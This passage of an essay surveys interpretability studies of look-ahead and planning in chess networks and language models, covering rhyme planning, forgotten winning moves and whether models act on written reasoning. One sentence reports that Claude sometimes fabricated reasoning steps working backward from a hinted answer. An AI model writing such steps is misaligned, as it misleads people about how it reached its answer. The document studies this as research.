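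Together, these experiments are strong evidence of look-ahead, though perhaps of a specialised kind. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the effects were weaker, and zeroing the single attention weight mattered less than zeroing the rest of the head.

In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner also told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect. He described two algorithms that the experiments could not distinguish. The network might detect an attractive checkmate and prepare for it, or it might take each possible first move and evaluate what could follow, and only the second method requires considering alternatives. The team also had no result in which adding a different future move to the activations made the network play toward that move, as similar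 edits did in Sokoban.

### Further ahead, and more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. Patching the seventh's had a small effect, and in one type of puzzle a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than on an untrained network, so seven moves is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

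How much a future move mattered varied between puzzles, depending on where that move and the two before it landed. It mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move and the player then moved somewhere else, less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the player recaptured on the square where the opponent had just landed. This order held for the third and fifth moves, and roughly for the seventh. One reusable routine explains this consistency more easily than a separate set of stored responses for each depth, although the routine seems to work much better for some exchanges of pieces than others.

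Cruz also looked for a second line of play in about 600 puzzles where the network gave two first moves roughly equal probability and each move had its own clear continuation. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

This is evidence that the network represents two futures at once, but the increase alone is not evidence that it compares them. Suppose two moves have probabilities of 45% each, and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If an intervention cuts the weight of the second move to a third of its original value, the first rises to 45/70, or about 64%, because probabilities must add up to 1, even if nothing about the first line changes inside the network. Cruz had only 36 to 111 puzzles for each plotted type, and concedes that the results cannot separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

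In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network also handles candidate moves largely separately. They broke its computation into features, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as one of the player's own pawns. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they took the 100 features with the most influence on that move. On average, the two sets had only 7.05% of their combined features in common. When the network clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average and those for the other move by 1.8%.

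The network may therefore score its candidate moves in parallel and compare them only at the output. This would still count as search over the next move if each score depended on where the move leads. But a network that matches each move against stored patterns could also work this way.

### The case against search

One critic accepts these measurements but denies that they show an algorithm. On this view, the network has learned patterns that span several moves. A pattern for a knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate must include the mating square, because the sacrifice is only good if the rook can get there. Information at that square will therefore affect the first move, and probes will detect it and attention heads will carry it back, even if the network never plays through the line. An algorithm would generalise to positions unlike any in training, whereas a store of patterns needs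 many examples to learn every detail that matters.

The critic tested this with the network's value output. If the network chooses the first move of a forced mate because it has computed the mate, its value output should also predict a win. The test used problems by human chess composers, which tend to look unlike positions from ordinary games. From 193,704 problems, the critic selected the 1,895 that followed normal rules, had a solution a chess engine could confirm and had only one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves, counting one turn by each side as a single move.

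The network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. Its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% in the mates it solved and about 30% in those it missed, and was about the same for long mates as for short ones. The network solved the longer mates more often, although a person or a search program would find them harder. When the winning side was far behind in material, this estimate fell to almost zero even if the network had chosen the winning move, whereas a player who had calculated the mate would know that the material deficit no longer mattered.

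Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that the network often got the first move right without understanding why it worked. His team had used the small network to remove puzzles with a naturally attractive first move. The critic had considered a similar filter but thought people would object that the problems had been picked to make networks fail. More fundamentally, Jenner had claimed that the network looks ahead, not that it runs a general search through possible outcomes. He thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

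The test is good evidence that the network does not reliably calculate mates. The weakest part of that evidence is that the network solved long mates more often than short ones. Composers of short mates have fewer moves in which to surprise the solver, so they may put more of the difficulty in the first move. A mate in eight also takes 15 single moves, which is beyond the range of the look-ahead that Cruz found, so the network must have found the first moves of long mates some other way. The constant 40% is harder to explain, because a network that looks seven moves ahead should be more confident about a mate in two than a mate in eight.

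Still, the value output does depend on future moves in some positions. When Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions using this output, the same attention head in layer 12 again mattered, with an average effect of 0.49 on the log odds of winning. The two sides used very different positions, and the critic conceded that the results could also come from a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps. This seems the most likely explanation of both sets of results.

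### Telling a pattern from a comparison

A network that matches multi-move patterns would depend on the winning line just as a searching network would, so more evidence of that dependence would not settle the argument. A more useful experiment would start with a line that the network rejects because it fails at the third move, and replace the activations at that move's target square with those from a board where the move works. If the network compares lines by their outcomes, it should then play the first move of the repaired line. Repairing a bad line is more informative than breaking a good one, because damage to the network is unlikely to make it choose one particular move that it had rejected. The Sokoban researchers did something similar when they reversed the signal from an obstacle and the network kept a blocked route.

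The reason the line fails should also be unfamiliar. For example, the defending piece could be a third knight, which a player can get by promoting a pawn but seldom does in real games. A stored pattern might not cover that defence, but a procedure that works out where knights can move should. The investigator would need many such cases with different pieces, and comparison positions with an equally unusual knight that does not stop the line.

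Jenner described a smaller experiment to Filan that comes fairly close. In a few positions with two ways to start a checkmate, disrupting one left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, but disrupting both made it fall sharply. Move probabilities must sum to one, which complicates Cruz's result, but this estimate is not divided between moves, so the same arithmetic cannot explain the fall. The estimate apparently reflected that either mate was enough. However, two stored patterns could have the same effect, and the team never turned the experiment into a systematic test.

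In one position that Lin and colleagues examined in detail, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the newer network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a pawn capture and 26.1% to another queen move. The researchers then took the feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook and copied it onto h7, which made the network treat the pawn there as protected. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. The network was therefore using information relevant to whether the capture would succeed, even though it preferred a different move.

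But when Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the checkmate, the probability of the same move rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect, and they trace the problem to the network giving too much weight to defence. A system that ranked moves by their outcomes would not need to consider its defence when it could end the game immediately. In this position, at least, something other than the outcome strongly influenced the ranking.

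### Winning moves that the last layers discard

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines the same problem in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The paper identifies the top-ranked move at each layer by silencing the contributions of all later layers and passing the result to the policy output. In many puzzles, which the paper calls forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the end.

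In one position, Black can win by sacrificing a rook with check. The probabilities below are for that move and the two that overtook it. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Black's move | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 with check (wins) | 88.0% | 86.9% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| Rook to f1 with check | 2.0% | 3.5% | 16.9% | 40.4% |
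| Rook to h1 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 23.0% |

The network estimated Black's chance of winning at 4.5% in the position before the sacrifice and 97.9% in the position after it. Its value output therefore reflected the win only after the sacrifice had been played.

The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using almost the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. In 87.3% of these puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. About 46% ended in checkmate.

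A middle layer could also rank the right move first by luck. These layers play weakly on their own, and early ones tend to rank captures highly, which 77.9% of the correct moves were. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Zeroing the single attention weight between the two target squares lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and in 61.6% it had a larger effect than zeroing all the other weights in that head. Probes found the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Part of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on untrained networks also did worse on the forgotten ones.

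The most direct test used puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the one attention weight removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of them. In those cases, look-ahead had put the winning move first and later computation displaced it. The other 70% are less clear, because the network may have used other look-ahead heads or ranked the move first for a reason other than look-ahead.

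### What displaces them

The researchers suspected that the network preferred safe play, so they scored moves with an older chess engine's hand-written formulas, which measure things like king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers gave increasing weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Steering the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Random changes of the same size helped much less, so the late preference for safety is probably an important cause of the failures.

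However, steering also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles in which no layer had put the right move first, so it may do more than recover solutions the network had already found. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices or direct attacks, and a network that plays more aggressively will find some of them without any further calculation. The 71.7% is best read as the share of puzzles the network gets right when it plays less cautiously, whether or not it had already found the answer.

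The training objective does not explain the discarded moves. Leela's own training search, run on the forgotten puzzles, gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move on average. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play that move. They were probably absent, so the network played cautiously, which works well in ordinary games. The later layers improve its play overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, compared with 1670 for the version that stopped at layer 13.

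### Influence on the move without control of it

The fourth part of the claim is that the result of the evaluation drives the action. The chess experiments show that this needs to be measured for each kind of position. In the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, disrupting the network's representation of a future move often changed its choice. In forgotten puzzles, that representation still raised the probability of the right first move, but not enough for the network to play the right move. Investigators therefore can't reliably predict the next action from a decoded winning line unless they also know how strongly that line affects the choice relative to other influences. Similarly, hippocampal replay does not always match a rat's next turn.

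A wrong answer is also weak evidence that a network did not look ahead, because a network that misses a mate in two may still have represented the mating move. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved, which was reasonable because they needed to know which line to look for. But this excluded positions in which the network looks ahead and still chooses the wrong move, so we cannot infer from their average effects how often look-ahead decides a move in ordinary play.

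It is also unclear whether the late layers discard the look-ahead or discount it for good reason. Look-ahead that reaches only a few moves will sometimes favor a sacrifice that fails later, so a general bias against sacrifices would be useful. The researchers do not explain how the network shifts toward more cautious moves. They found that 63.4% of forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the final layer's feed-forward part, which processes each square separately, so they located much of the change there. They found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but ran their causal tests on only one.

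Combining two of their interventions would help show what steering recovers. An investigator could steer the network away from caution and zero the attention weight that carries information back from the third move. If the recovered solutions then disappear, steering had let the look-ahead determine the move. If most remain, the network was probably just playing more aggressively. However, other look-ahead heads could also be supplying the information, so the investigator would have to block those too.

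## Planned words and written look-ahead in language models

A chess network can compute a winning line and then play a different move. Investigators can look for a similar gap in a language model's activations, where the model may select a word well before writing it. They can also look in the text that many models write before they answer, which may list possible moves, predict replies and reject options. This text is not internal search, but readers can easily take it for a record of how the model chose.

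### A rhyme chosen before the line

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. Researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had set out to show that the model did not plan, and expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line.

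They broke the model's activations into features, as Lin and colleagues did with a chess network, and traced how the features influenced one another. The important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the word "rabbit". They also promoted features that usually come before a comparison, which helps explain why the model wrote "like a".

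The researchers then changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", and the words before it changed too ("His hunger was a powerful habit"). When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the change at other positions had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

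This is strong evidence that the model represented a later word and used it to choose earlier ones. Breadcrumbs are an unlikely explanation, because representing "rabbit" hardly helps to predict "His". How often the model plans is less clear. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model sometimes improvises.

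### What each team counts as a plan

Several teams have since looked for the same ability in models anyone can download and inspect, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call implicit planning universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models and found that only one used a plan stored at the line break. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, report that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, improvises when it completes the carrot poem. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the teams tested for planning.

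| Test | What the investigator has to show |
|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and a lead-in that suits it |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature promotes a later word, and suppressing it changes the next word, changes something in between and removes the later word |
| Maar and colleagues | Changing the activations at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line leads to the new rhyme even without the first |
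| Ma and Rui, decodable plan | A probe reads the rhyme word from the line break much better than from later positions |
| Ma and Rui, causally active plan | Replacing the activations at the line break with those from another poem changes the rhyme |

Neither of Ma and Rui's tests checks whether a planned rhyme affects the words leading up to it. A model could pass both by storing a rhyme sound at the line break and not using it until the last word.

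### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen first tested planning over a very short distance. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant", so a model needs some information about the noun to choose the right article. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five were right in more than 80% of the cases that required "a", the more common article. The two smallest always chose "a", the next two did better as size increased, and only the largest was right in more than 80% of the cases that required "an".

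Features for "accountant" were active when the largest model chose the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely where it was correct. Where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, so the models seem to use the coming noun mainly to override their default of "a".

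To check whether the "accountant" features were simply associated with the word "an", the researchers boosted them while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single stored phrase, but that explanation is less plausible for a second task, in which five dogs become one and the model has to write "is" before the number. Smaller models could often work out the answer but couldn't use it early enough to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

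These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But the plan reaches only one word ahead, and each prompt has one obvious answer, so the model has little to compare.

### Whole lines

Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models 985 first lines of couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of them. It seemed to start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it got the sound to match.

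The researchers then suppressed the features for that sound and boosted those for another. The largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the original and altered lines and had the model complete each while they kept boosting the features for the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme about as often from either line, so the altered line had not made the rhyme noticeably easier to reach.

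Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with 23 models. They averaged each model's activations over lines ending in one sound, such as "-ick", and over lines ending in another, such as "-ain". They then added 1.5 times the difference between these averages to the model's activations at the end of a new first line, and most models produced the new rhyme nearly as often as they normally rhymed. Next they gave each model only the second line, without its last word. All the models filled in the intended sound more often than chance, and did so about as often for lines written with the added difference as for ordinary ones. The words before the rhyme must therefore have favoured it.

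Both results could be right. The boosted sound was still influencing Hanna and Ameisen's models when they completed the lines, which could hide a small benefit from the lead-in. Maar and colleagues' check is more sensitive, but it does not show when the plan began. A line that ends "in the night" would pass even if the model had settled on "night" only two words earlier. Hanna and Ameisen found features of this kind in a small minority of couplets. In one Gemma model, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect to two attention heads, which usually influenced the output only toward the end of the second line. Many models may therefore plan a short phrase rather than a whole line.

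The location of the change also matters. In most of the 23 models, the method worked well only at the last word of the first line, which is the word the model has to rhyme with. Changing the activations there is almost like giving the model a different first line, and is comparable to replacing the whole grid for the grid-world agent. A model that looks back for a rhyme only when it needs one would respond in the same way. Changes at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

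Ma and Rui compared the two positions. Their probes could read the coming rhyme word at the line break in the largest model of each of three families. The probes' advantage at the line break over the next position grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest. Ma and Rui then copied activations from a poem with a different rhyme into the model, at all layers at once, and counted how often it switched to that rhyme.

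| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

No model except Gemma-3-27B exceeded 7% at the line break, though each figure comes from only five pairs of poems with 20 completions each. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break at about layer 30. Patching five attention heads there produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. Probes also find information about the planned rhyme at the line break in the other large models, but these models apparently don't use it and instead take the rhyme from the first line when they generate the rhyming word.

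### Planning and improvising in the same model

Gemma-2-2B completes the carrot poem with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no feature that met their criteria for planning at any point in the line. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. The model seemed to choose it by combining features for the sounds in "grab it" with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Two models can therefore produce the same rhyme even if only one of them planned it.

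The same small model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. Just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" that came several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the sorting rule, and the program failed its test.

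Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, and its formula contained the factor n + 2. The researchers traced a plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the task description. A language model's activations at a given word depend only on that word and the ones before it, and the description presumably named the kind of number after "find". If so, the feature could not have been part of a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it changed the program. Investigators should also check that a supposed plan appears only once the model has the information needed to make it.

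### Why a target word is not a comparison

The carrot poem is the best evidence that a language model compares alternatives in its activations, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time. But the model could have ranked the two words by how strongly "carrot" and "grab it" suggest each one, and only then worked out a line for the chosen word, without evaluating the line each word would require.

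The "green" experiment suggests that the model did not check its target, because it wrote a line ending in "green" even though this broke the rhyme. A maze network that does not compare paths would similarly follow an active path into a wall. But the test may not have been fair. The injected feature could have been too strong for the model to reject, and in at least one version the researchers also suppressed both rhyming words, which left no good alternative.

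A better experiment would keep both words active but make it harder to write a line ending in one of them. For example, the prompt could forbid "like" and "as", which makes "rabbit" harder to lead up to but no worse as a rhyme. If the model compares possible lines, the "rabbit" features should weaken at the line break and the "habit" features should strengthen. Forbidding two words that neither line needs should have no such effect. A model that picks the rhyme word before considering the rest of the line would keep "rabbit" and write a more awkward line.

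Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied how far ahead small transformers plan and how they treat alternatives, using models they had trained themselves. They compressed all of a network's activations before its answer into a short code, and measured how much information that code contained about the network's state at each later token. On sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. On path-finding problems it stayed high. For short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, which the researchers note resembles working backward from the goal. How far ahead a model prepares therefore seems to depend on what its task requires.

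As an earlier section described, the same networks carried information about a correct path they did not take. On long paths, training them to predict several tokens at a time raised the ratio of information about this unused path to information about the decoy from 1.45 to 1.82, and raised accuracy from 60% to 85%. On short paths, both figures fell slightly. These results are correlations, so they do not show that the networks compared the two paths.

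### Search trees in written reasoning

Alternatives are easy to find in a model's written reasoning, but the model may have written them to fit a choice it had already made. Anthropic found that when Claude received a hint about the answer to a hard maths problem, it sometimes worked backward from the hinted answer to produce steps that led to it. Those steps lead up to a planned answer, much as "like a starving" leads up to the planned rhyme "rabbit".

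*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* tests whether the alternatives a model writes down affect its move. The researchers chose four-in-a-row, which Holton and colleagues used with brain-damaged patients. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably much rarer in training data than chess, so models have fewer memorized moves to draw on.

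The tournament had 27 entrants and 1,404 games. Many companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 entrants whose full reasoning was available, including one model at two levels of effort. GPT-5 converted each of their 9,696 pieces of reasoning into a tree. The first level contains the moves the player considered, the second contains the replies it expected, and so on.

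A person also drew the trees for 140 pieces of reasoning. GPT-5's tree had the same depth as the person's in 98.6% of cases and was identical in 75%, and most mismatches were small. GPT-5 missed somewhat more moves at deeper levels, but it also added some that were not there, so the total numbers of moves were close. Extraction errors are therefore unlikely to explain the main results.

Depending on the model, the deepest line in a tree averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers took this breadth into account, they found no effect of depth on winning, although 14 entrants are too few to detect a small effect.

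### Two ways to value a move

The researchers then asked which way of using the tree best predicted the moves. They scored each position by adding points for the player's patterns, such as two or three pieces in a line, and subtracting points for the opponent's. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the tree and passes the scores back, keeping the lowest score at the opponent's turns and the highest at the player's. The myopic rule scores only the position immediately after each first move.

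Suppose a model considers moves A and B and writes down two replies to each:

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 and 3 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 | 1 |

Move A looks better at first but allows a damaging reply. Both rules turn a move's value V into a probability by dividing e<sup>V</sup> by the sum of e<sup>V</sup> over all the moves considered. The myopic rule therefore gives A a probability of 95%, while the full-tree rule gives it less than 1%. Comparing these predictions with the model's moves over many turns shows which rule fits better.

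A third rule mixes the two:

V = (1 − γ) × score of the position + γ × value passed back from the next level

This is the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the full-tree rule when γ is 1. In the example, the choice switches from A to B once γ exceeds 0.375.

Thirteen of the entrants had enough usable data, and the myopic rule fitted every one of them better than the full-tree rule. On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the right move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero in every case. The researchers also simulated players that followed each rule, and their method identified the correct rule for 12 of the 13.

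The results varied a little more when they scored positions with a broader set of patterns. The myopic rule still fitted better for every entrant, but γ was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of them. A model with a γ of 0.44 would choose B in the example, so some models may make some use of the replies they write down.

The scores also include a little look-ahead. Three opposing pieces in an open line lower the score immediately, because the opponent can complete the line next turn. A model that rejects a move because it has written down the opponent's winning reply would therefore look myopic. The fits are good evidence that models make little use of long sequences of moves, but weaker evidence that they ignore the opponent's next move.

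### Cutting the reasoning

The researchers therefore also removed parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose again using the reasoning that was left. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision so that the model could not copy it.

| What the researchers removed | How often the move changed in the three models |
|---|---|
| The final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% |
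| Also everything about the largest rejected option | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Also everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, after restoring paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, after also restoring paragraphs on the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

Removing the discussion of the chosen option often changed the move, so the written reasoning clearly affects the choice. But the models nearly always returned to their original move once they could read the paragraphs about first moves, and restoring the paragraphs about replies added almost nothing. The researchers conclude that the models write deep look-ahead but do not act on it.

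However, the restored paragraphs could contain the results of that look-ahead. A model might examine several replies and then write that a certain square "looks strong". This verdict mentions only a first move, so it would be restored with the first group of paragraphs, and the model could follow it without rereading the analysis behind it. The experiment therefore shows that the final choice does not need the deep lines once the rest of the text is available, but the deep lines may still have affected the verdicts in that text.

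An investigator could test whether a model uses its written look-ahead by changing an opponent's reply early in the reasoning so that a good move now loses, deleting everything after that reply, and letting the model continue. If the model uses its look-ahead, it should write a different verdict and choose a different move. An equally large change to a reply that does not affect the result should not change the model's choice.

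### Comparison with people

People do not write down their search trees, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, inferred them from moves in the same game. Their model of a player scores positions by their patterns and repeatedly extends the line that currently looks best. It drops branches with low scores and sometimes overlooks a pattern. It predicted 40.8% of 40 people's moves in games not used to fit it, and versions without tree search did worse. The squares it visited in its search also correlated with the squares that ten players looked at (0.54 on average).

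Thirty people then played five sessions each, and their average rating rose by 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, and estimated that slightly worse scoring of positions lowered ratings by about 7. Planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile app. In a separate experiment, people planned more deeply when they had more time to move but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

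The fitted depth for people was 4 to 6 moves, and the depth in the language models' text was at most 3.5, but these figures measure different things. The human figure is the length of the best line in an inferred tree. It is higher than people's own accounts suggest, which van Opheusden and colleagues explain by saying that their model plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching without changing its choice. The figure for language models counts the moves they named and leaves out anything they worked out in their activations. The contrast between the rules is more informative, because tree search improved the predictions for people and worsened them for every language model.

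Even that contrast depends on which people the models are compared with. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses van Opheusden and colleagues' results, which show a search about five moves deep, only to model an expert. The "fast and flat simulation" in its title refers to how newcomers think. The language models had probably seen little of four-in-a-row, so newcomers may be the fairer comparison, and shallow search is not unusual among them.

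The language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may plan differently. Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason. Ordinary training on text gives a model the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, and a poor early choice can prevent it from getting the reward. Models with more of this training may therefore learn to plan further ahead, both in their activations and in the text they write.
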